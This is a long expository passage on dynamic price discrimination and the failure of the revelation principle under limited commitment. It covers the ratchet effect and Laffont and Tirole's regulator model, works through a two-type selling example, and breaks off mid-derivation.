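# Dynamic price discrimination under limited commitment and the revelation principle

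## Repeated selling, private values and the revelation principle

Dynamic price discrimination means charging a returning customer a price that depends on what she previously bought or declined to buy. Any seller that deals with the same people repeatedly and keeps records can do it. The seller infers from past choices that, for example, someone who paid 20 for a ride last week will probably pay 20 this week, and someone who closed the app at 20 might have paid 15.

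A purchase gives the seller evidence about the buyer. A ride-hailing company that has learned what a passenger will pay has a reason to change its original prices, and an online shopper who expects prices to respond to her behaviour may fill a cart and abandon it to influence later offers. Both examples come from a Columbia Business School article on the research of its economist Laura Doval. If firms could commit to never using this evidence, buyers would have no reason to hide anything. Firms often cannot make that commitment, so buyers hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect.

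Mechanism design is the branch of economics that economists use to find the best selling scheme. Its main tool, the revelation principle, lets them study only schemes in which customers truthfully report what the good is worth to them. The standard version assumes that the firm keeps all its promises, including those about how it will use the reports.

### A buyer, a firm and a selling scheme

Suppose a firm can sell a buyer one unit of a service in each of two periods. Supplying it costs nothing. The buyer values a unit at 2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 with probability 0.2, and her value is the same in both periods. She knows her value, but the firm knows only the probabilities. Both discount the second period by a factor of 0.9, so a payment of 1 in the second period is worth 0.9 in the first. The arithmetic is the same for a large population of buyers, 80 per cent of whom have the high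 value.

Economists call the buyer's private information her type. Here her type is how much she values the good, which is either high (H) or low (L). A mechanism is the rule by which a buyer's messages determine what she gets and what she pays. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize he shared, compares a mechanism to a machine that compiles and processes messages. A price tag is a mechanism with two messages, "I buy" and "I don't". Auctions and haggling are mechanisms with many more messages. In a direct mechanism, the buyer's message is a report of her type, which here means stating her value.

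Nothing obliges her to state it honestly. A direct mechanism is incentive compatible if no type gains by reporting another type. Write q(H) for the probability that a buyer who reports the high value gets the unit and t(H) for her expected payment, and likewise q(L) and t(L) for the low report. Incentive compatibility for a single sale then consists of two inequalities:

- High type: 2q(H) − t(H) ≥ 2q(L) − t(L)
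- Low type: q(L) − t(L) ≥ q(H) − t(H)

A scheme that looks fair can easily fail such a test. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example in which an object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 100 or 20 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends trade at the midpoint. A seller whose true value is 0 expects a profit of 30 if he is honest, since the price will be 10 or 50. If he claims 80, he sells only half the time, but at 90, so he expects 45. He therefore does better by lying, and the plan cannot work as described.

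Buyers can also stay out, so the participation constraint requires that each type do at least as well by taking part. With an outside option worth zero, this means 2q(H) − t(H) ≥ 0 and q(L) − t(L) ≥ 0.

Together these constraints determine what it costs the firm to serve a low-value buyer. Take a single sale. The most that the firm can charge the low type is her full value, so t(L) = q(L). A high type who reports the low value gets the same terms and keeps 2q(L) − q(L), which is q(L). If the firm wants her to report truthfully, it has to leave her at least that much, a surplus that economists call an information rent. Her payment is therefore at most 2q(H) − q(L), and the firm's expected revenue is

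0.8 × [2q(H) − q(L)] + 0.2 × q(L) = 0.8 × 2 × q(H) + 0.2 × (−3) × q(L).

The number −3 is the low type's virtual value, which is her value minus the rent the firm must leave to higher types if it serves her. For every low-value buyer there are four high-value buyers, each of whom must get a rent of 1, and 1 − 4 = −3. The high type has no one above her, so her virtual value is her value, 2. Laffont and Martimort (2001) derive the general formula for a monopolist with two types of customer in their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*. The low value is reduced by the gap between the two values times the odds of meeting a high type, which here gives 1 − (0.8/0.2) × (2 − 1) = −3.

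Since the low type's virtual value is negative, the firm does best to set q(L) = 0. It charges 2, sells only to the high type, and earns 1.6, whereas it would earn 1 by charging 1 and selling to everyone. If the probability of a high value were below one half, the low type's virtual value would be positive and the firm would do better to charge 1. At exactly one half, the firm earns the same from either price.

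With two periods, the firm sets its second price after seeing whether the buyer bought in the first. Economists predict behaviour in such situations with perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In slides for *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta reduce it to two requirements. Each player's strategy must be optimal at every point given what that player then believes, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Suppose that the firm charges 2 in the first period and that every high type buys while every low type refuses. After a refusal, the firm must believe that the probability of a high value is 0. If half of the high types refuse as well, a refusal comes from a high type with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds, and the firm's best price is still 2. Bayes' rule fails to apply only after events that the equilibrium rules out, such as a purchase when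 every type was expected to refuse.

### The revelation principle and its proof

A firm looking for the best way to sell has too many schemes to check one by one. It could post a price, run a lottery, haggle over several rounds, offer coupons, or invite bids, and each scheme has its own equilibrium to work out. The revelation principle lets the firm consider only direct mechanisms in which truth-telling is optimal, because these can reach any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism.

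Suppose, for example, that in a single sale the firm invites the buyer to name her own price. It always accepts bids of 1.30 or more, accepts bids from 0.80 up to 1.30 half of the time, and rejects anything lower. The high type, who values the good at 2, gets 0.70 from bidding 1.30 and expects 0.60 from bidding 0.80 (half of 1.20), so she bids 1.30. The low type, who values it at 1, would lose money at 1.30, so she bids 0.80 and expects 0.10 (half of 0.20). Both types bid below their values, so neither bid is a report of the buyer's value.

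The firm could instead ask the buyer for her value and commit to give her the terms that a buyer with that value would have obtained by bidding. A buyer who answers "2" gets the unit for 1.30, and one who answers "1" gets it half of the time, for 0.80. Outcomes and payments are the same as before, and answering truthfully is now optimal. A high type who answered "1" would get the terms of the lower bid, and her choice of the higher bid showed that she likes those terms less.

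The general proof has the same two steps. Let a mechanism accept messages m from any set whatever, giving the buyer the good with probability q(m) for an expected payment t(m). In equilibrium a buyer of type θ sends her best message, m*(θ), so that

θq(m*(θ)) − t(m*(θ)) ≥ θq(m) − t(m) for every message m.

We can construct a direct mechanism that takes a reported type, finds the message that type would have sent, and applies the original mechanism's rule to that message. A buyer who reports θ′ gets q(m*(θ′)) and pays t(m*(θ′)). The inequality holds for every message, including m*(θ′), so type θ does at least as well by reporting θ as by reporting θ′. The direct mechanism is therefore incentive compatible and has the same outcome as the original.

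The same argument works with many participants, using a trusted mediator who collects confidential reports and simulates everyone's strategy. As Myerson puts it, anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could already have gained by lying to himself in the original mechanism, which is impossible in equilibrium. His version also covers hidden actions. The mediator computes what each person would have done and recommends it, and obeying is then also optimal.

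The revelation principle makes the theorist's problem much simpler. Laffont and Martimort note that a menu never needs more options than there are types, so with two types, searching over all selling schemes reduces to choosing four numbers, q(H), t(H), q(L) and t(L), subject to four inequalities. Few firms ask customers to declare their values, and the principle does not imply that they should. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher finds the best direct mechanism and then translates it into a realistic one. Here the realistic mechanism is a posted price of 2.

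The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the first version in 1973, for mechanisms in which each participant has a best message whatever the others do. In the late 1970s several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to participants who have only probabilistic beliefs about one another. The principle guarantees that truth-telling is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but there may be other equilibria. For example, a high-value buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing at a price of 2. Economists usually assume that she buys, because the firm could make her strictly prefer buying by cutting the price by a cent.

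### What the proof takes for granted

The proof of the revelation principle has the mechanism carry out the buyer's strategy for her. This works only if the mechanism can reproduce that strategy, the firm is bound by the result, and what the firm learns does not affect what happens later.

The assumption that a direct mechanism can imitate the equilibrium is mild here, because there is one firm, the buyer's only moves are messages and purchases, and the equilibrium specifies what each type would do. The assumption is restrictive when two sellers each control part of the outcome. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the revelation principle then fails in its simple form, because messages that nobody sends in equilibrium can support outcomes that a pair of direct mechanisms cannot reach.

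The firm must also deliver what the rule prescribes. As the MIT notes put it, "The key to the revelation principle is commitment." In the bidding example, a buyer who reports "2" reveals that she would pay 2, but the firm must still sell to her at 1.30. If the firm could withdraw the offer after hearing the report, it would, and a buyer who foresaw this would not report "2".

The demand about information is less visible because it has no effect in a single sale. Suppose the firm posts a price of 1. Both types buy, so the firm learns nothing about the buyer's value. The corresponding direct mechanism asks the buyer to report a type and then sells at 1 whatever the report. Allocation and payment are the same, but the firm now knows the buyer's type. In general, Doval and Skreta (2018) observe in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* that a designer who relies on the standard revelation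 principle ends up knowing the agent's true type. If the firm and the buyer never deal again, this knowledge is useless and the two schemes are equivalent. If they do deal again, the schemes are equivalent only if the firm will not use what it knows.

The standard revelation principle relies on the seller's commitment to future terms. A shop that honours today's price tag is bound by the result of today's sale. To avoid using what it learns from that sale against the buyer, it would also have to fix tomorrow's prices today and keep to them. Otherwise, as Bester and Strausz (2001) proved in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, the buyer may report truthfully with probability less than one.

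Even within a single bargain, a party's incentive to be honest can depend on what he knows when he reports. Myerson repairs the midpoint plan by having the mediator lower the probability of trade to 5/6 when only one side is eager (a seller whose value is 0 or a buyer whose value is 100). The price is then 20 if the seller is eager and 80 if the buyer is. When both are eager, they always trade, at a price of 50. Under this plan an eager seller expects 33.33 whether he is honest or lies, which is just enough to keep him honest. But this works only because he reports without knowing the buyer's answer. If he first learned that the buyer was eager, he would expect 50 from honesty and 5/6 of 80, about 67, from lying.

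### The best plan for a firm that can promise everything

If the firm has full commitment, meaning that it can bind itself today to all future terms, the revelation principle applies to the whole two-period relationship. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a survey of long-term contracting, Pavan derives this explicitly from the seller's ability to commit. Since the buyer's value never changes, the buyer needs to report it only once, at the start.

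What matters to each type is the discounted number of units she receives and her discounted total payment. Let Q(H) and Q(L) be those numbers of units. Each lies between 0 and 1.9, because a unit in both periods counts as 1 + 0.9. The reasoning from the single sale carries over. The low type pays her full value, Q(L), the high type must keep a rent of Q(L), and expected revenue is

0.8 × 2 × Q(H) + 0.2 × (−3) × Q(L) = 1.6 Q(H) − 0.6 Q(L).

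The firm therefore sets Q(H) at its maximum of 1.9 and Q(L) at zero. It charges 2 in both periods, sells twice to the high type and never to the low type, and earns 1.6 × 1.9 = 3.04. The low type's incentive constraint holds, since she would lose 1.9 by imitating the high type.

The plan is the best single-sale plan carried out twice, and Laffont and Martimort prove the same result for a supplier whose cost is private and constant. They note that the principal can run such a contract by having the agent reveal the type once, before any trade, and then repeating the one-period contract. Laffont and Tirole (1988) also state that the optimal mechanism is the static one when the private information is drawn once for the whole relationship. The result depends on the value being fixed, because a committed firm would restrict sales only in the first period if the buyer drew a new, independent value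 each period.

Other plans to which the firm could commit do worse. In the table, a buyer who is indifferent buys.

| Prices to which the firm commits | High type buys | Low type buys | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in both periods | both periods | never | 3.04 |
| 2, then 1 for everyone | both periods | second period | 2.50 |
| 1, then 2 for everyone | both periods | first period | 2.44 |
| 1 in both periods | both periods | both periods | 1.90 |
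| 2, then 1 only for those who refused | second period | second period | 0.90 |

In the last row, the firm uses what it has learned. Under the best plan, a refusal in the first period identifies the buyer as a low type, so the firm knows that a price of 2 will sell nothing and a price of 1 would bring in 1 for certain. Supply costs nothing, so cutting the price to 1 would raise second-period profit by 1 and leave no one worse off. Valued from the start, this gain is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

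The high-value buyer anticipates this. Paying 2 leaves her with nothing, while refusing once and then paying 1 leaves her with 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.9. So she refuses, and the firm loses all its first-period sales. To get her to buy in the first period while still offering the discount to those who refuse, the firm would have to lower its prices enough to leave her 0.9. That costs 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in expectation for a gain of 0.18, and revenue comes to 2.50. This is 0.54 less than 3.04, and the loss equals the low type's probability times the discount factor times the absolute value of its virtual value, 0.2 × 0.9 × 3.

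The firm must therefore keep quoting 2 after a refusal, even though it then knows the buyer will not pay that price, because high-value buyers pay 2 only as long as refusing gains them nothing. Laffont and Martimort note the same feature in their contract, where the principal carries out an inefficient plan even though everyone knows the agent's type by the second period. Here, the buyer with value 1 never gets a service that costs nothing to supply, so 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38 of potential surplus is lost.

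The buyer does not have to promise anything. Many models of long-term contracts assume that a customer who signs must stay to the end, but Pavan notes that if the customer has enough money, the seller can usually spread the payments so that she wants to stay anyway. At a price of 2 in each period, neither type ever loses by participating, so neither has to be bound to stay.

Full commitment also gives an upper bound on what the designer can achieve, which is why Doval and Skreta call it useful. A firm that can promise anything could promise to behave exactly as an uncommitted firm would, so it can never do worse. In this example, a less committed firm therefore cannot earn more than 3.04.

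### Grades of commitment

Full commitment is a demanding assumption because it requires that a court enforce the contract to the letter and that the two parties be unable to replace it by mutual agreement. Laffont and Martimort call the ability to rule out renegotiation an extreme assumption about the perfection of the judicial system, and say that such commitment is very difficult in practice and often impossible.

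Under a weaker form of commitment, the firm signs a long-term contract that binds it unless both sides prefer to change it. Renegotiation therefore leaves neither party worse off, whereas a breach can hurt one of them. The possibility of renegotiation is enough to undo the plan that earns 3.04. After a refusal, the firm proposes lowering the price from 2 to 1, and a buyer with value 1 has no reason to object. High-value buyers who expect this proposal will refuse at first too. The contract still protects a buyer who has paid in advance for both periods, because the firm cannot charge her more in the second, whatever it has learned about her.

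Some models assume partial commitment. Pavan cites one by Rahul Deb and Maher Said in which a seller can commit to the contract it gives each customer but not to the contracts it will offer customers who arrive later. Laffont and Tirole describe work by David Baron and David Besanko on a regulator who can set new terms in the second period but has to be "fair" to the firm it regulates.

With the least commitment, the firm cannot bind itself even to its current rules. It can offer the buyer a menu, learn her type from her choice, and then withdraw the menu and demand her full value. A buyer who expects this will not choose honestly, so the problem arises within a single sale. Doval and Skreta leave such cases to other work, including studies of sellers who break the rules of their own auctions.

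They study what economists usually mean by limited commitment in repeated selling, where a firm is bound by this period's mechanism but free to choose a new one next period. A shop honours today's shelf price but makes no enforceable promise about next month's. The buyer likewise decides each period whether to take part. In the example, such a firm will charge 1 in the second period to anyone it has identified as a low type and 2 to anyone it has identified as a high type, whatever it may have announced at the start.

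## The ratchet effect and what Laffont and Tirole found

When the buyer decides whether to buy today, she knows how such a firm will use her choice. How much the firm then loses from the ratchet effect depends on its opening price.

### The example without commitment

In the last period the buyer's choice cannot affect later prices, so she accepts any price up to her value. The firm therefore sets the best price for a single sale given its current belief. That price is 2 if the firm thinks the probability of a high value is above one half and 1 if it thinks the probability is below one half. At exactly one half, either price is optimal.

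Suppose the firm wants full separation, in which every high type buys in the first period and every low type refuses. Waiting for the discount is worth 0.9 to a high type, so she buys now only if the opening price is at most 1.1. At that price, the firm earns 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 in the first period and 0.9 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.62 from the second, for a total of 2.50.

The firm can also charge 1 in the first period. Both types then buy, so its belief stays at 0.8, and it charges 2 in the second period. It earns 1 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 2.44. A high type buys in the first period because buying gives her 1 and refusing could give her at most 0.9.

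The best opening price is 2, even though some high types will refuse it. Out of every 100 buyers, 80 are high types. Suppose 60 of them buy and 20 refuse, along with all 20 low types. A refusal then comes from a high type with probability one half, so the firm loses nothing by charging 2 again. If it does, a high type gets nothing whether she buys today or refuses, so she is willing to do either. This semi-separation earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the first period and 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 from the second, for a total of 2.64.

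At least a quarter of high types must refuse. If fewer did, the firm's belief after a refusal would fall below one half and it would cut its price to 1, so every high type would prefer to refuse. At a price of exactly 2, high types are indifferent and more than a quarter could refuse, but the firm can rule this out by lowering the price slightly. At 1.99, a high type gains 0.01 by buying, so she is indifferent only if a refusal brings a price of 1 about 1.1 per cent of the time. The firm will randomise like that only if its belief is exactly one half, which requires exactly a quarter of high types to refuse.

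The same reasoning covers every opening price between 1.1 and 2. A quarter of high types refuse, and the firm offers the discount after a refusal just often enough to keep high types indifferent between accepting and refusing. Revenue is then 0.6 times the opening price plus 1.44. At 1.5 that is 2.34, less than the firm earns at either 1.1 or 2, so the firm should not choose a price in between.

Write δ for the weight of the second period, which is 0.9 in the example.

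| Opening price | Who buys at first | Second price | Revenue at δ = 0.9 | Revenue for any δ up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everyone | 2 | 2.44 | 1 + 1.6δ |
| 1.1 (2 − δ in general) | all high types | 2 after a purchase, 1 after a refusal | 2.50 | 1.6 + δ |
| 2 | three quarters of high types | 2 | 2.64 | 1.2 + 1.6δ |
| 2, with full commitment | all high types | 2 | 3.04 | 1.6 + 1.6δ |

Full separation falls short of full commitment by 0.6δ, because the discount needed to make high types reveal themselves grows with the value of what they give up. Semi-separation falls short by 0.4 whatever δ is, because one fifth of all buyers are high types who put off a purchase at 2. Semi-separation is therefore better when 0.6δ exceeds 0.4, or δ is above two thirds. When δ is lower, the firm does better to offer the discount and learn every buyer's type.

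The lecture notes *DG monopoly with Fixed Types* give the general formula for the share of high types who buy under semi-separation as (μ − r)/(μ(1 − r)), where μ is the prior probability of a high value and r is the low value divided by the high one. Here the share is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.75. It approaches 1 when almost all buyers are high types and 0 when μ is close to r.

### Take the money and run

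If the second period stands for many later purchases, δ can exceed 1. With δ = 1.5, a high type who reveals herself gives up 1.5, so full separation requires an opening price of 0.5.

At a price of 0.5, the low type also wants to buy. She gains 0.5 today, then leaves when the firm takes her for a high type and charges 2 from then on. She loses nothing by leaving, because a firm that knew her true value would charge her all of it. Economists call this strategy "take the money and run". Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, use the phrase for a high-cost supplier who sells large volumes at high prices early in a contract and then breaches it.

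If the firm paid 0.5 to anyone who refuses, to keep the low type from buying, the high type would want that payment too. The firm would then have to cut the opening price to zero to get her to buy. At that price the low type would gain 1 by buying, so the payment for refusing would have to rise again.

No scheme ends this chase. Take any first-period scheme, with probabilities q and payments t as in the single sale. If the firm learns each buyer's type, two inequalities must hold:

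- High type: 2q(H) − t(H) ≥ 2q(L) − t(L) + δ
- Low type: q(L) − t(L) ≥ q(H) − t(H)

The δ in the first line is what a high type gains later by passing for a low type. The second line has no such term, because a low type gets nothing later whatever the firm believes. Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves q(H) − q(L) ≥ δ. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so if δ exceeds 1 the firm cannot separate the types.

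In a single sale, only the high type's incentive constraint limits the firm. With repeated sales, the compensation offered to high types also attracts low types, so both types' incentive constraints bind. Semi-separation remains possible because it offers no such compensation. With δ at 1.5, an opening price of 2 earns the firm 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6, compared with 4 under full commitment.

This can happen even in a short relationship. If the example had three periods, the last two would together weigh 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and a high type would reveal herself at the start only if the price were 0.29 or lower. So the firm's belief after a run of refusals cannot fall below one half while two or more periods remain. If it did, the firm would charge 1 from then on, and to win high types in the period before, it would have needed a price that low types would also have accepted.

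### From planned economies to regulated firms

Economists first studied the ratchet effect in centrally planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its target could expect a higher one next year. Martin Weitzman and Bengt Holmström analysed it around 1980, assuming that planners announce in advance how they will revise targets. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983, published in a journal in 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole objected that planners rarely do this. A planner may be replaced by someone who feels no obligation to follow the announced plan, and a plan that covers every future contingency for many factories takes a great deal of work to write.

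In their model, a planner pays a factory a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. The factory's productivity is either high or low, and only the factory knows which. After seeing the first year's output, the planner resets both the fixed sum and the bonus. A low-productivity factory never makes a profit in the second year, so it chooses the output that is best for it in the first. A high-productivity factory can do the same, or it can match the low-productivity factory's lower output, giving up profit in the first year to get easier terms in the second.

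Freixas and colleagues show that each first-year bonus leads to exactly one equilibrium outcome. Factories pool if hiding costs little compared with the later profit, and separate if it costs a lot. In between, a high-productivity factory hides with some probability, just as a quarter of the high types refuse to buy in the pricing problem.

If the planner raises the bonus, a factory that hides its productivity by holding back output loses more. In their worked example, the cost of production rises with the square of output, and the factories discount the second year by 0.9, as in the selling example. If one type is half as productive as the other, full separation requires a first-year bonus at least 1.34 times the social value of output, net of the cost of raising public money. If the less productive type is only 10 per cent less productive, the bonus has to be three times that value. So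 it costs more to separate similar factories, and the planner also gains less by doing it.

In the regular case, where a higher bonus always makes hiding more costly, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as it would be if there were only one year. The planner may also choose a scheme so harsh that a low-productivity factory shuts down, even when the planner would keep both types running in a one-year problem. A high-productivity factory can then hide only by producing nothing.

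Freixas and colleagues expected the argument to apply well beyond planning, for example to a typist who works fast and is given more to type. But with only two possible ability levels, some separation was always possible. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, who was one of Freixas's coauthors, next asked what happens when ability can take any value in a range.

### Laffont and Tirole's regulator

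Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, consider a regulator that needs a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The project's cost is c = β − e, where β is the firm's intrinsic cost, which is the same in both periods, and e is its manager's effort to reduce costs. A lower β means a more efficient firm. The regulator sees c but neither β nor e, so it cannot tell whether a low cost comes from efficiency or effort. It knows only the probability distribution of β over an interval.

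The regulator reimburses the cost and pays the manager an additional amount s. The manager's payoff is s − ψ(e), where ψ(e) is the disutility of effort and rises faster the harder the manager works. Public money is costly to raise, so the regulator wants to leave the manager with no more than necessary. The manager can quit at any time and get zero.

If the regulator knew β, it would ask for the effort e* at which the manager's disutility from one more unit of effort equals the one unit of money it saves. It would pay ψ(e*), leaving the manager no surplus. If ψ(e) = e²/2, then e* is 1 and the payment is 0.5. A firm known to have a β of 10 would have to bring its cost down to 9.

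A firm with a β of 9.9 that passes for this one needs an effort of only 0.9 to reach a cost of 9. That effort costs the manager 0.405, so the manager keeps 0.095 of the payment, which is nearly the whole difference of 0.1 between the two firms' βs.

With a single period and a standard condition on the probabilities, the regulator can separate all types by offering a menu in which more efficient firms choose lower costs and earn more. With two periods and no commitment, it chooses the second menu after seeing the firm's first-period cost. Laffont and Tirole justify the lack of commitment by noting that one administration cannot bind the next, and that contracts for new tasks or technologies are hard to write in advance.

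### Why no scheme separates every type

Laffont and Tirole prove that no scheme the regulator offers in the first period has an equilibrium that reveals every firm's type. If one did, the regulator would know β exactly after the first period and would leave the firm no rent in the second.

Suppose a firm behaves in the first period like one that is slightly less efficient. Its own first-period choice maximized its payoff, and the payoff is almost flat near a maximum, so a small departure causes only a second-order loss, proportional to the square of the lie. But the later rent is first-order, because it is about as large as the lie. If the loss today is half the square of the lie, a firm that overstates its β by 0.01 loses 0.00005 today and gains about 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 tomorrow.

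The full proof also rules out a case this intuition leaves open, in which the regulator designs a first-period scheme that is not flat near the firm's honest choice and punishes even small exaggerations. For a firm of type β, let D be the slope, at the truth, of its first-period payoff as a function of the type it claims to be.

A firm that claims a slightly lower β than its own gets no rent later, because the regulator will set terms that are too demanding for it and it will quit. To deter this claim, the first-period payoff must not rise as the claimed β falls, so D must be at least 0.

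A firm that claims a slightly higher β gains a later rent worth δ per unit of exaggeration. To prevent that claim, the first-period payoff must fall by at least δ per unit as the claimed β rises, so D must be at most −δ.

No slope can satisfy both conditions, yet the slope exists for almost every type. This is because the proof first shows that the cost c must rise with β in a separating equilibrium, and an increasing function has a slope almost everywhere.

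The two conditions conflict because the firm can take the money and run. A penalty of δ per unit for exaggerating costs is also a reward of δ per unit for understating them, and a firm that collects the reward can quit before the harsher terms begin. Laffont and Tirole contrast this with standard signalling models, where separation is possible because the loss from being taken for a worse type is about as large as the gain from being taken for a better one. In their model the firm can always leave, so a mistaken belief about its type can help it but never hurt it. Baron and Besanko found that separation is feasible when the regulator has to treat the firm "fairly" in the second period.

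Malcomson (2016), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information*, finds a similar result for agreements between parties whose private information is continuous and fixed. Full separation is again impossible, provided that the parties continue the relationship efficiently once the information is revealed.

### How much pooling

An impossibility result for a continuum of types might seem to be an artefact of the continuum, since in the selling example with two types the firm could separate them at a price of 1.1. Laffont and Tirole checked this by taking a finite number of types and letting it grow. Let ψ(e) = αe²/2, where α measures how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. For two neighbouring types, adding the two incentive constraints as in the selling example gives approximately

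α × (gap between types) × (gap between costs) ≥ δ × (gap between types).

The gap between types cancels, so the two costs must differ by about δ/α however similar the firms are. Efficient effort is 1/α, so when δ is 0.9, each step in cost must be about 0.9 times efficient effort. Eleven closely spaced types would need costs spread over about nine times efficient effort. Separation is technically possible, but it requires absurdly high effort from some firms and absurdly low effort from others.

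This also explains why a regulator who is almost sure of the firm's type should learn almost nothing more. If all possible firms are nearly alike, a single cost target for everyone wastes very little. A second cost level would have to be a fixed distance away, so the firms that chose it would work far too much or far too little. Laffont and Tirole show that, when uncertainty is small, any scheme that beats the best single target must induce either nearly all firms to choose the same cost or a very complicated equilibrium, in which firms far apart in efficiency still choose the same cost and the preferred choice between two costs switches infinitely often along the range of types. They say they could not prove that a single target is the best scheme. In the same situation, a regulator with commitment would separate every type.

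Under a single target, efficient firms exert little effort while inefficient firms have to work hard. The least efficient firms may even work harder than they would if the regulator had full information. The ratchet effect thus shifts effort towards the least efficient firms, but when types are equally likely and the disutility of effort is quadratic, average first-period effort is the same as under commitment. In the second period, the regulator returns to a menu, efficient firms work harder, and earnings become more dispersed.

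With larger uncertainty, the regulator can sort firms into groups. Each group is an interval of types that all choose the same cost, so the regulator learns only which interval a firm belongs to. For quadratic disutility, any two of the costs in such an equilibrium must differ by at least δ/α. Under the same condition on the probabilities as before, such an equilibrium exists if the regulator offers only costs more than δ/α apart, though it may have only one group.

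Laffont and Tirole solved the two-type case in a 1987 companion paper. Both incentive constraints generally bind there too, and several kinds of equilibrium are possible. In one, both types randomise between two costs, so neither cost reveals the type for certain. Laffont and Tirole found the optimal scheme numerically. With more types, the number of possible configurations grows so fast that even numerical work becomes difficult.

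They also allowed β to change slightly between periods. A single target for everyone then does better than separation if the two values are close enough. They concluded that without commitment a regulator or an employer can give people only weak incentives.

### Renting against selling

Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, returned to the buyer with two possible values but allowed any finite number of periods. The seller either rents out the good each period, as in the example, or sells a durable version once.

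In the example, renting and selling earn the same with two periods but not with three. To get high types to reveal themselves at once, the seller has to leave them a surplus of 1.71 whether it rents or sells. If it rents, it would have to charge 0.29 for the first period, which attracts the low type too. If it sells the durable good, it can charge 3.71, because the good is worth 2 × 2.71 = 5.42 to a high type. The low type stays away because the good is worth only 2.71 to it. A buyer who pays 3.71 owns the good, so the seller cannot use what it has learned to charge that buyer more later.

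In lecture notes also titled *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Liang sets out Hart and Tirole's ranking of the seller's profits. The seller earns the most with commitment, less by selling the durable good, and the least by renting it out without commitment. If a seller who rents out the good can sign a long-term contract that both sides may later renegotiate, its profit rises to the level from selling. Selling also has a commitment problem, the Coase conjecture, because the seller is tempted to cut the price for those who have not yet bought.

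The ranking changes when the renter cannot recognise its customers. An anonymous buyer's refusal does not affect her next price, so a high type has no reason to refuse at 2, and the firm charges 2 in every period. In the example, the firm earns 3.04, the same as under full commitment. A firm that keeps no records, and whose customers know this, earns 0.40 more than one that recognises its customers and cannot promise to ignore what it knows.

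When the rental firm does recognise its customers, it learns little until late in the relationship. According to the theory summarised in *Dynamic Pricing Experiment*, a laboratory study based on Hart and Tirole's model, rental prices stay constant until close to the end. That fits the three-period calculation, in which the compensation for revealing a high value is large enough to attract low types too until little time remains.

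### What made these problems hard

None of these models could be solved by assuming truthful reports and writing down four inequalities. Even in the two-period selling example, the best outcome has the high type refuse with probability one quarter. She is indifferent between accepting and refusing, but this probability keeps the firm willing to charge 2 again, and that price keeps her willing to randomise. Laffont and Tirole construct an equilibrium in which every firm in an interval mixes between two costs, in the only proportion that leaves them all indifferent given the menus the regulator will offer after each cost.

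Beliefs and offers therefore have to be solved for together. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, show how complicated this becomes when the buyer's value also varies randomly. In their model, the buyer's value in each period is high with a fixed probability that only she knows. Suppose the high value is 1, the low value is 0.5, and every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The firm's first price is 0.6, and there is no discounting.

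A buyer who values the good at 1 today gains 0.4 by buying, after which the firm charges 1. If she refuses, the firm charges 0.5, and she gains 0.5 if her value is high again. So she buys only if the chance that her value stays high is at most 0.8. The most valuable customers, whose chance is higher than that, refuse, so a purchase is weaker evidence of a good customer than it would be if everyone answered honestly. But the firm charges 1 after a purchase only because enough good customers still buy, and their decision to buy depends on the prices they expect the firm to charge.

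By the same reasoning, the firm must randomise at higher prices. At low prices, the buyer may reject an offer below her value to convince the firm that her value is low. Loginova and Taylor find that the firm often does best with a price that reveals nothing about the buyer's value. In some equilibria it charges less than the lowest possible buyer value, so that no buyer is tempted to reject the offer to signal a low value.

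Finding the firm's best offer requires comparing the equilibria that follow each offer it could make. The revelation principle would reduce these offers to a short list. Without it, the firm might gain from a menu with more options than there are types, or from options that several types choose at random, and each menu leads to its own complicated set of beliefs and later offers. Laffont and Tirole give an example in which the menu has only two costs, yet firms neither all choose the same cost nor sort themselves into intervals.

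Economists responded by considering fewer kinds of scheme. Freixas and colleagues worked mostly with a fixed sum plus a bonus, and allowed at most two options when they considered other schemes. The figure of 2.64 in the selling example comes from comparing posted prices, so a lottery or a longer menu might earn more.

In a footnote, Laffont and Tirole call their impossibility result an extreme illustration of the general failure of the revelation principle in repeated relationships without commitment. They also cite a 1985 working paper by P. Kumar that contains a weaker version of the principle, in which the informed party reports a probability distribution over its possible types rather than a single type.

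## Why truthful reporting to the firm stops being enough

The selling example has just two types, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show the revelation principle failing.

Suppose the firm uses a direct mechanism in the first period, sees the buyer's report, and wants that report to be truthful. The first-period terms must then make up for the later discount, which is worth 0.9 to a high type who reports the low value:

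- High type: 2q(H) − t(H) ≥ 2q(L) − t(L) + 0.9
- Low type: q(L) − t(L) ≥ q(H) − t(H)

The firm can charge the low type at most q(L), which leaves 2q(H) − q(L) − 0.9 as the most it can charge the high type. Second-period sales add 1.62, so total revenue is

0.8 × [2q(H) − q(L) − 0.9] + 0.2 × q(L) + 1.62 = 1.6q(H) − 0.6q(L) + 0.90.

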